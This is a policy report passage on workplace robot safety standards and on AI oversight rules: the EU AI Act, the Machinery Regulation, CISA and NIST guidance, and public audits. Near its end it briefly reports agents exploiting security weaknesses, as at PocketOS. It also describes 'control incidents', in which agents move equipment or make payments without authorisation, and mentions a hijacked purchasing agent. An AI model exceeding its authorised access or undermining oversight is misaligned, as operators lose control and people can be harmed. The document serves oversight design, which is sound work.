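| Speed and separation monitoring | The measured distance to a person | Slows or stops the robot to keep a minimum distance | Automatically, once the person is far enough away |
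| Power and force limiting | Contact, or the possibility of it | Keeps the force and pressure of contact below set limits | Depends on the installation |

The forklift's automatic stop worked like a protective stop with automatic restart, in a place where someone could be inside unnoticed.

None of these functions replaces isolation during repairs, but some repairs require the robot to move. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a worker who adjusted a sensor in 2018 and then had the robots restarted to check the repair. The worker watched two cycles, entered one robot's area during the third, and died when the arm came down. For work close to a moving robot, ISO 10218 provides a manual mode that limits the robot to 250 millimetres a second and lets it move only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the worker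 lets go or squeezes hard.

Force limits depend on the part of the body. For a hand trapped against a surface, the limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and for the face it is 65 newtons. There are separate limits for pressure, because a narrow edge can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. These limits are harder to check when an AI gripper picks up unfamiliar objects, because an integrator may have tested the robot with a rounded plastic part and not with a sharper object such as a screwdriver.

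### How far away a person must be

For speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to be able to stop before a person walking towards it can reach it. The required distance is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's. T_r is the reaction time, from when the person moves to when the brakes engage, and T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop. B is the distance the robot travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm reaching past the point where the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

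Walking speed is usually assumed to be 1.6 metres a second. In an example cell, the robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes steadily to a stop in another 0.3 seconds, so B is 0.15 metres. C is 0.2 metres and Z is 0.1 metres.

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.19 metres

An AI vision system that takes 0.2 seconds longer to process each image would increase the required distance between the person and the robot. Both keep moving during that time, so the distance grows by (1.6 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.52 metres, to 1.71 metres. If the robot's arm can reach 1 metre in every direction, the area people must keep out of grows from about 15 to 23 square metres. A factory without that much space could keep the original distance by slowing the robot by more than half, from 1 metre a second to about 0.48, assuming it brakes just as hard.

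The calculation has to use the longest delay, not the average. If the vision system normally takes 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.3, the engineer must plan for 0.3 or have a separate timer stop the robot whenever an image is late. Missed detections also count as delay. If a camera takes ten images a second and the system misses a person in three in a row, that adds 0.3 seconds to the delay, or 0.78 metres to the required distance. If the model never detects someone crouching behind a pallet, no distance is enough, so the cell needs another kind of sensor or a fence. The formula also doesn't cover someone who runs.

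### Robots that learn, share a model or walk

An integrator measures stopping time and distance for a particular robot, load and program. A learned controller may use a faster path or a heavier load that makes those measurements invalid. As with the sewage pumps, a separate controller should therefore enforce fixed limits on speed, force and space that the learned controller can't change.

Remote updates can make earlier test results invalid. After an update to the vision model, the employer needs to measure the delay again and check that the system still detects people in the positions and clothing common at that site. Comparing checksums shows that the software has changed, but not whether it now takes 0.2 seconds longer.

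When a fleet of robots shares a model, an error that each factory hardly ever sees can be frequent across the fleet. Suppose a model misses one in 100,000 people who approach, and each robot cell has 20 approaches a day. A single cell would have a miss about every 14 years, but a fleet of 500 would have one every ten days. Most misses would harm nobody, and each factory could reasonably regard its own as a fluke. If factories reported them, the manufacturer could correct the fault long before any one factory noticed a pattern.

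Stopping a walking robot can be dangerous. An ordinary robot arm can cut its motor power and hold its position with brakes, but a two-legged humanoid may fall over if it loses power. If it is 1.7 metres tall, it could hit someone about that far away. It could sit down before cutting power, but if that takes two seconds, a person could walk another 3.2 metres towards it in that time.

Existing standards only partly cover the risk of humanoid robots falling. Suresh and colleagues describe an American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, but fall hazards need more specific rules. In 2025 ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. International standards commonly take about three years to write. In the meantime, a manufacturer has to make its own case that a humanoid is safe. The simplest way to do so is to fence the robot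 off, but that removes much of the advantage of a robot built to work where people do.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and includes rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess the hazards that could arise as its behaviour develops in the intended way. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe.

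Under the regulation, an independent body must assess a self-evolving system that uses machine learning if it performs a safety function, such as detecting people so that a robot can stop. A learned model that only decides how to grip a box doesn't need this assessment merely because it learns. Goseong shows that safety functions and ordinary tasks can be hard to separate, since a sensor that only looks for boxes can also start a movement that kills someone.

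The rules are less clear about a model that learned during development but stays unchanged in the factory. "Self-evolving" suggests a machine that continues to change, while many industrial vision models change only when the supplier sends an update. If authorities read the term narrowly, few of these models will need an independent assessment.

Software that performs safety functions must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer or operator must keep that data for a year. A log of safety-software versions must cover five years after each upload. National authorities can request these records to check compliance. The records could settle questions like those about Goseong, but only if someone requests them before the retention period ends. The Washington investigators published their forklift report 29 months after the death.

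A customer who changes a machine can also become responsible for it. If a factory retrains a robot in a way the manufacturer didn't plan for, and the retraining creates a new hazard that requires significant new protection, the factory may take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the changed machine.

### Who may stop the line

ISO 10218 requires an emergency stop wherever a person can start or control the robot. Anyone close enough should be able to press it, but it only helps if someone is there. According to Layne, after a robot killed a worker in the US for the first time, in 1979, the robot kept running and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes.

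Restarting a machine should be more restricted than stopping it. In September 2026 another worker died in Goseong, this time at a food factory. 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, reports that staff stopped a palletising machine after a fault, dealt with the fault and told workers to leave, then restarted the machine without noticing that one worker was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. The worker died four days later. Police and the labour ministry were still investigating, but personal padlocks are designed for this situation. Each person who enters locks the power switch with their own padlock and takes the key, so the machine can't restart until everyone has come out.

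People don't always follow such procedures. In June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, entered a robot cell at the Ajin car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. A robot restarted and crushed her. According to the US Department of Justice, the law required a lockout procedure to cut the power, but The Trussville Tribune reports that nobody in the cell had followed it. Prosecutors quoted by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram said that in the previous 15 minutes, workers had entered cells without lockout at least five times while their supervisors were present, and supervisors had done so themselves in two other instances.

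Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation. The court imposed a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and ordered $1 million in restitution, weekly lockout inspections and an anonymous way for employees to report safety concerns. An operator is unlikely to insist on stopping the line when a supervisor walks into a live cell.

Lockout takes time, which puts pressure on workers to skip it. If a line has 12 minor faults in a shift, each taking 30 seconds to clear, and lockout adds five minutes each time, the line loses an extra hour of production. Workers who skip lockout look efficient until someone gets hurt. Insurance Journal's *Washington Paper Mill Fined Nearly $650K in Machine Operator Death* (2024) describes an operator who asked for help with a box-stacking machine four times in one hour before it killed the operator. The state found that the machine had no safety guards. The machine may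 not have been a robot, but repeated calls about the same machine are a good reason for a supervisor to stop it.

Temporary workers may find it harder than others to stop a line. Suresh and colleagues found 114 claims from the temporary-help industry, 98 of them from people working in manufacturing. They note that temporary workers often lack safety training and familiarity with the site. 静岡労働局's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a Japanese labour-office record, describes an agency worker who leaned in to check a welding line in June 2025. A transfer robot trapped the worker against a welding jig, and the worker died the following January.

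Employers can reduce the pressure by counting stops without penalising the people who make them, and by treating repeated faults as an engineering problem. At the water-bottling plant, employees said loose strips of plastic often set off the forklifts' alarms. Better wrapping would have reduced the alarms and given employees fewer reasons to reach under the forks. AI vision could help by telling plastic from people. But if its extra delay requires a larger protected area, people walking past will stop the robot more often, and staff will have a new reason to switch the protection off.

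## What laws, standards and guidance require, and what surveys and audits find

Robot safety standards set limits on force and distance, which an inspector can measure. Rules on overseeing AI rarely contain such numbers. Most require a trained supervisor, a log and a way to stop the system, but don't specify what share of errors the supervisor must catch.

### When the EU's AI Act takes effect

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains some of the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight. Most of them apply to "high-risk" systems, and the Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For an AI pump controller, the provider is normally the vendor and the deployer is the water utility.

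The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, sets the new dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for uses on the Act's own list, including critical infrastructure |
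| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

AI in machinery will mostly follow the Machinery Regulation instead, with equivalent requirements due by August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so later copies are exempt too. If a vendor sells its first AI pump controller in November 2027, a private utility could buy an identical one in 2035, and neither the vendor nor the utility would have to meet the high-risk requirements. Plants often keep control equipment for decades, so the exemption can matter long after the rules start.

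It is less clear what counts as a significant change to a learned model. If a vendor retrains a controller every month, the controller's behaviour might change considerably while its documented design stays the same.

### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk

The Austrian regulator RTR summarises the critical-infrastructure category as AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical plants aren't on this list, although some of their AI may fall under the rules for products.

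Under the 2026 amendments, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The European Parliament and Council state that systems meant solely for efficiency, automation or convenience have no safety function. The vendor decides what a system is meant for, so it could describe a pump controller as a way to save energy. The part of the definition about dangerous failures should limit this, because the controller's failure could flood a street regardless of its stated purpose.

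However, an explanatory passage in the original Act, reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, describes these components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. Read literally, this includes an AI alarm that monitors pumps but may exclude the AI that controls them, even though that AI could do more damage.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions on 19 May 2026. They aren't binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects authorities to use them as a benchmark. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples:

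| AI system | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic without changing the lights | No | Only provides information |
| Predicts sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | A safety component in the water supply |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | None given |
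| Warns a grid control room of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the EU AI Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure a "narrow gateway", because a system must meet several conditions at once to fall within it. The examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines are hard to reconcile. The Commission counts one anomaly detector for power grids as high-risk without giving a reason, but excludes another whose findings a human operator checks. Yet according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the same guidelines state that human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

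The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. It points out that a false warning doesn't cause an outage, but doesn't discuss missed warnings. In Ohio in 2003, operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. An AI warning system that usually works could encourage the same mistake.

The sewer controller simulated by Tian and colleagues might not be high-risk, since the Commission's only sewage example concerns drinking water. A bus-priority system like San José's probably would be high-risk. The Commission's high-risk examples include traffic controllers that give some road users priority, partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock and block ambulances. But these examples predate the July amendments, and a vendor could now argue that faster buses are purely a matter of efficiency.

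### What the vendor must build and the operator must do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
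- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

Awareness of automation bias is harder to test than a stop button, which an inspector can press, and it may achieve little. In the experiment with dark and light cells described earlier, a warning hardly reduced the errors people made when the AI was wrong. A vendor could display a similar warning, and a utility could train its staff to repeat it, without staff catching many more errors.

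A sewer system may have no safe state to stop in during a storm. Article 14 could sensibly be read to mean that a pumping station's stop button should start the fallback controller, but it doesn't specify this.

The article sets a numerical requirement only for AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. Elsewhere, the Act requires vendors to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but it doesn't require anyone to report the accuracy of the people supervising it.

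The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the operator to follow the vendor's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The mention of authority is useful because competent staff may still have to phone for permission to stop the AI, as some did at Yokkaichi.

If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. A utility can suspend use safely only if it can run its pumps without the AI. Article 26 doesn't require it to prove this beforehand, so a utility could find only when it suspends the system that its staff no longer remember how to run the pumps themselves.

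Deployers must also keep the automatically generated logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months may be too short for seasonal faults. If a controller mishandles an October storm and nobody notices until the following September, the logs will be 11 months old, and the deployer may have deleted them. If a utility uses a hosted model, the vendor may control the most useful records.

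The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act weakened a general training duty that applies to all AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as possible, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they must take measures to help staff develop it, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent, though the Act doesn't require them to pass an exam.

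A company can therefore have the right documents without having working oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often present an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends that they name the reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention and whom to call next, and that they record what happened when the AI behaved abnormally. That record is the best evidence of these, because a company can write the rest before anyone has ever intervened.

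### Reporting serious incidents

The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on reporting, gives the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude many disruptions. A blackout that ends after eight hours is arguably reversible, although it might still count because of the harm it caused.

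Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the vendor must report an incident to the authorities once it has established a likely link to its AI system. There are also final deadlines, counted from when the vendor or deployer learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Most other serious incidents | 15 days |

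The first report can be incomplete. The vendor must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that might affect later analysis of the cause. A utility that wants to replace a faulty model quickly should therefore save an exact copy of the model and its settings.

Much of this may not apply to infrastructure. Where other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on the vendor, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, this limit would apply under the draft guidance to critical infrastructure covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. Other incidents would go through the sector's own channels.

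This avoids duplicate reports, but it could leave gaps. The article's exemption depends on the vendor's duties, while in infrastructure the operator is often the company with duties under NIS2. NIS2 also concerns the security of networks and information systems, so if an AI forecast is simply wrong and sewage floods a street, staff may not recognise it as a cybersecurity matter. Even if they report it, the authority might not learn that AI was involved.

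Article 73's duty to report infrastructure incidents formally applied from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. In practice, the duty probably can't begin until those rules take effect in December 2027.

### What the nine agencies recommend for plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is much closer to a control room. It has four principles, and the fourth deals with oversight and failsafes. This table adds an illustrative version of each recommendation for a pumping station and a way to test it:

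| Recommendation | In the pumping station | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| List the AI components and whatever relies on them | The inflow forecaster, the pump scheduler and the maintenance planner | Switch off the forecaster on a dry day and see what else stops |
| Log inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity | Water levels, forecasts and pump commands under an ID that no person uses | Reconstruct one command chosen at random |
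| Add points where a person must intervene | Approval before the AI takes a station out of service | Insert a wrong request during a drill |
| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | Return to fixed pump levels when forecast errors grow too large | Replay data with known errors and time the switch |
| Plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI | Staff run the pumps by hand | Run a full shift without the AI |

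The recommendation on thresholds is part of the third principle, but the fourth depends on it. Because a problem can escalate before operators know about it, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state as triggers to bring in a person. That works for slow faults, but the tank in the earlier example overflowed before an operator could respond, so the triggers should also start the fallback.

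The agencies want operators to know how often the AI raises false alarms and misses real problems, and to compare the false alarms with how common real problems are. This comparison, described earlier for rare errors, is unusual in official guidance. It would help a buyer question a vendor who advertises only a detection rate.

CISA and its partners also expect human oversight to keep operators in practice for emergencies, and they recognise that people who depend on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. Approving recommendations probably won't keep operators in practice by itself, because the operators Bainbridge described kept their skills by running the process.

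The guidance is voluntary and leaves each operator to decide how many errors people should catch, how quickly the fallback should start and how often to rehearse. That is understandable for a document that covers both dams and traffic lights, but a plant could adopt every recommendation and still choose a threshold that is never reached. The agencies acknowledge that existing technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for plants. BP and several companies that sell network or security products contributed to the guidance.

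### What the 2026 guidance adds for agents

The May 2026 guidance on AI agents, the source of the hypothetical purchasing agent described earlier, concentrates on limiting what agents can access. In announcing it, CISA (2026) advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems. It also recommends several layers of defence, continuous monitoring and managing the risks within a company's existing security procedures. Access limits are the easiest of these to verify, because an engineer can try a forbidden action and see whether it is blocked.

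In October, US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the document's term for advanced AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but NIST and its partners say the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

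Several of the practices would suit a utility, including rehearsing incidents, building ways to block or shut down agents quickly, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses. That assumption fits what reportedly happened at PocketOS.

The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Two examples are moving physical equipment and making payments without authorisation. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. Companies could use these definitions to count events that rarely become public.

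However, they would miss many failures in plants. An AI controller that stops a pump because of a bad forecast has made a mistake within its authority, so this isn't a control incident. The hijacking of the purchasing agent isn't one either, because NIST and its partners treat an attacker's commands as instructions. A utility would need to count wrong decisions and attacks separately.

Responsibilities after an incident are also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the roles of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarification. A utility should agree on the division of work in its contract with the vendor rather than wait for that clarification.

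### Standards still in preparation

Technical standards could make the AI Act's general duties more specific. A vendor that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission has requested standards on human oversight and record-keeping, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*.

The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, when the timeline was last updated. That standard covers quality management at companies that provide AI, and the rest were still in development.

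*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, describes a September 2026 draft standard on human oversight as containing terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. A standard this general can require vendors to test oversight, but it is unlikely to specify how many minutes a grid operator has to respond.

Work on logging is somewhat further along. In May, the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC sent out a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, has reached its final draft. In the meantime, some national authorities offer their own advice. For example, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, published *Human oversight guideline* (2025) and plans to update it as the standards develop.

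Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor its systems and correct problems. An auditor checks whether the company has such a management system and follows it. Certification doesn't guarantee that a particular operator can spot a wrong recommendation.

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) comes closer to specifying results. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document their human oversight and the proficiency of their AI operators, and that they have a working way to disengage systems that don't perform as intended. NIST has been preparing a version for critical infrastructure, which could turn these general aims into tests for particular kinds of plant.

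### Sector rules that require a test

Some older rules for electricity and nuclear power require proof that people and backups can do their jobs. These rules are examples of measurable duties, although they weren't written for AI.

The North American grid standard EOP-008 requires major grid operators to have a backup for their control centre and to test it every year, recording how long the changeover takes and running the backup for at least two continuous hours. Another standard, TOP-010, requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has failed, a warning that FirstEnergy's operators did not have in 2003.

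US nuclear operators need a personal licence. To keep it, they must pass an operating test every year and a written examination about every two years. The annual test could easily include a wrong AI recommendation, because the examiners and simulators are already there.

US water rules are less demanding. Under a 2018 law, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to automated systems, prepare an emergency plan, and review both every five years. The law doesn't require them to show that they can run without the automation, even though a small utility may have only a few people who know how to operate its pumps by hand.

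### Must oversight work, or only exist?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He argues that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. The policies can then make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm and somebody to blame when it fails.

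Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's justification and evidence, and reject them.

Much of this criticism applies to Article 14. The abilities it lists are mostly preconditions for oversight, such as understanding the system and having a stop button. A vendor can document all of them without testing whether a tired supervisor notices a mistake during a night shift. Article 14 does require that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and an authority could interpret that word as requiring evidence that oversight works.

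Green's criticism applies less directly to industrial plants. Green studied government decisions, often about individuals, where a human reviewer may be the only safeguard. A pumping station can also have output limits, a fallback controller and a float switch, so a weak supervisor is less dangerous there, provided the other safeguards work. Company agents that approve payments or change records are much closer to Green's cases.

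Defenders of general duties can reply that no single test would suit every system. Article 14 requires measures in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, which lets each sector choose its own. A fixed rule, such as requiring a person to approve every action by an agent, might produce thousands of approvals that nobody reads. It could also cost too much, as Gardhouse and colleagues warned in their 2026 legal paper on agents.

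This is a good argument against a universal number, but not against requiring each operator to choose one and test it. The grid and nuclear rules show that sectors can set such a requirement. The water rules don't set one, and the AI Act doesn't supply a test when a sector has none.

Such a test can be small. Suppose a utility inserts wrong AI recommendations into its normal drills and wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its operators catch at least 90 per cent of them. Catching all of 29 inserted errors would be enough. If operators caught only 90 per cent on average, their chance of catching all n would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 29. A control room with five shift teams could reach that number in a year with about six errors per team.

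If the operators instead caught 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 46 and 88 per cent. That range would be too wide to rank control rooms, but it would be enough to reject the 90 per cent claim. Operators may also be more alert in drills than usual, so the utility should treat the figure as optimistic.

### Audits, registers and surveys

Public audits have mostly examined whether governments know what AI they use and have assessed its risks. Many agencies haven't completed these early steps.

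An agency needs a complete list of its AI systems to plan how to shut each one down. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on its review of 23 agencies. Twenty of them together listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. The lists from 15 of the 20 had missing or inaccurate information, and some entries turned out not to be AI.

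Federal agencies had assessed the risks of AI in each critical-infrastructure sector, such as energy and water, and a GAO report from December 2024, which is more relevant to plants, examined 17 of these assessments. All of them identified uses of AI, but none fully measured the level of risk, which requires both the likelihood of an event and the harm it would do, so the agencies couldn't properly match protective measures to risks. The assessments were first attempts on a short deadline. They also covered whole sectors, so an individual power company may have done much better.

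In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and received details of 433 systems. The organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of them. For about a third of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the AI was meeting expectations. The court relied on what the organisations reported, so it may have missed systems that they forgot or didn't recognise as AI.

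City audits are rarer. In 2023, New York State's comptroller audited New York City's use of AI, looking closely at four agencies, including the police and the buildings department. The comptroller concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI and that the agencies had developed their own incomplete approaches. The audit predates the rapid spread of AI agents, and the city has since done more, so it is weak evidence about the present.

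Public registers could help outsiders check such systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Netherlands and the UK now have national ones, but registers are often far from complete. Only about 5 per cent of the systems in the Dutch audit were in the public register, and a British parliamentary committee found just 33 entries in the UK's register in January 2025. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead of the EU's public database. There are good security reasons for this, but researchers will find these systems harder to count, even when registers improve.

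Register entries also describe plans more often than results. San José's published review of its bus-priority system explains who manages the system and how staff can turn it off, which is more than many cities disclose, but it doesn't give the number of times staff have done so.

Surveys can reach private companies that public auditors can't, but many are about investment. Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial control systems, surveyed more than 1,500 manufacturers in 17 countries for a 2025 report and found that 95 per cent had invested in AI or planned to within five years. That figure doesn't measure oversight, and it combines manufacturers that have invested with those that only plan to. Rockwell also benefits from the impression that everyone is buying AI.

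The audits by GAO and the Dutch court don't fill this gap, since they didn't count how many operators had rehearsed a shutdown or run their equipment by hand. A survey could ask companies for the date of their last full shift without the AI, how long the changeover took, and how many deliberately inserted errors the staff caught. A company that had never run such tests would have to leave the answers blank, so these questions would be more useful than "Do you have human oversight?", to which almost any company can answer yes.
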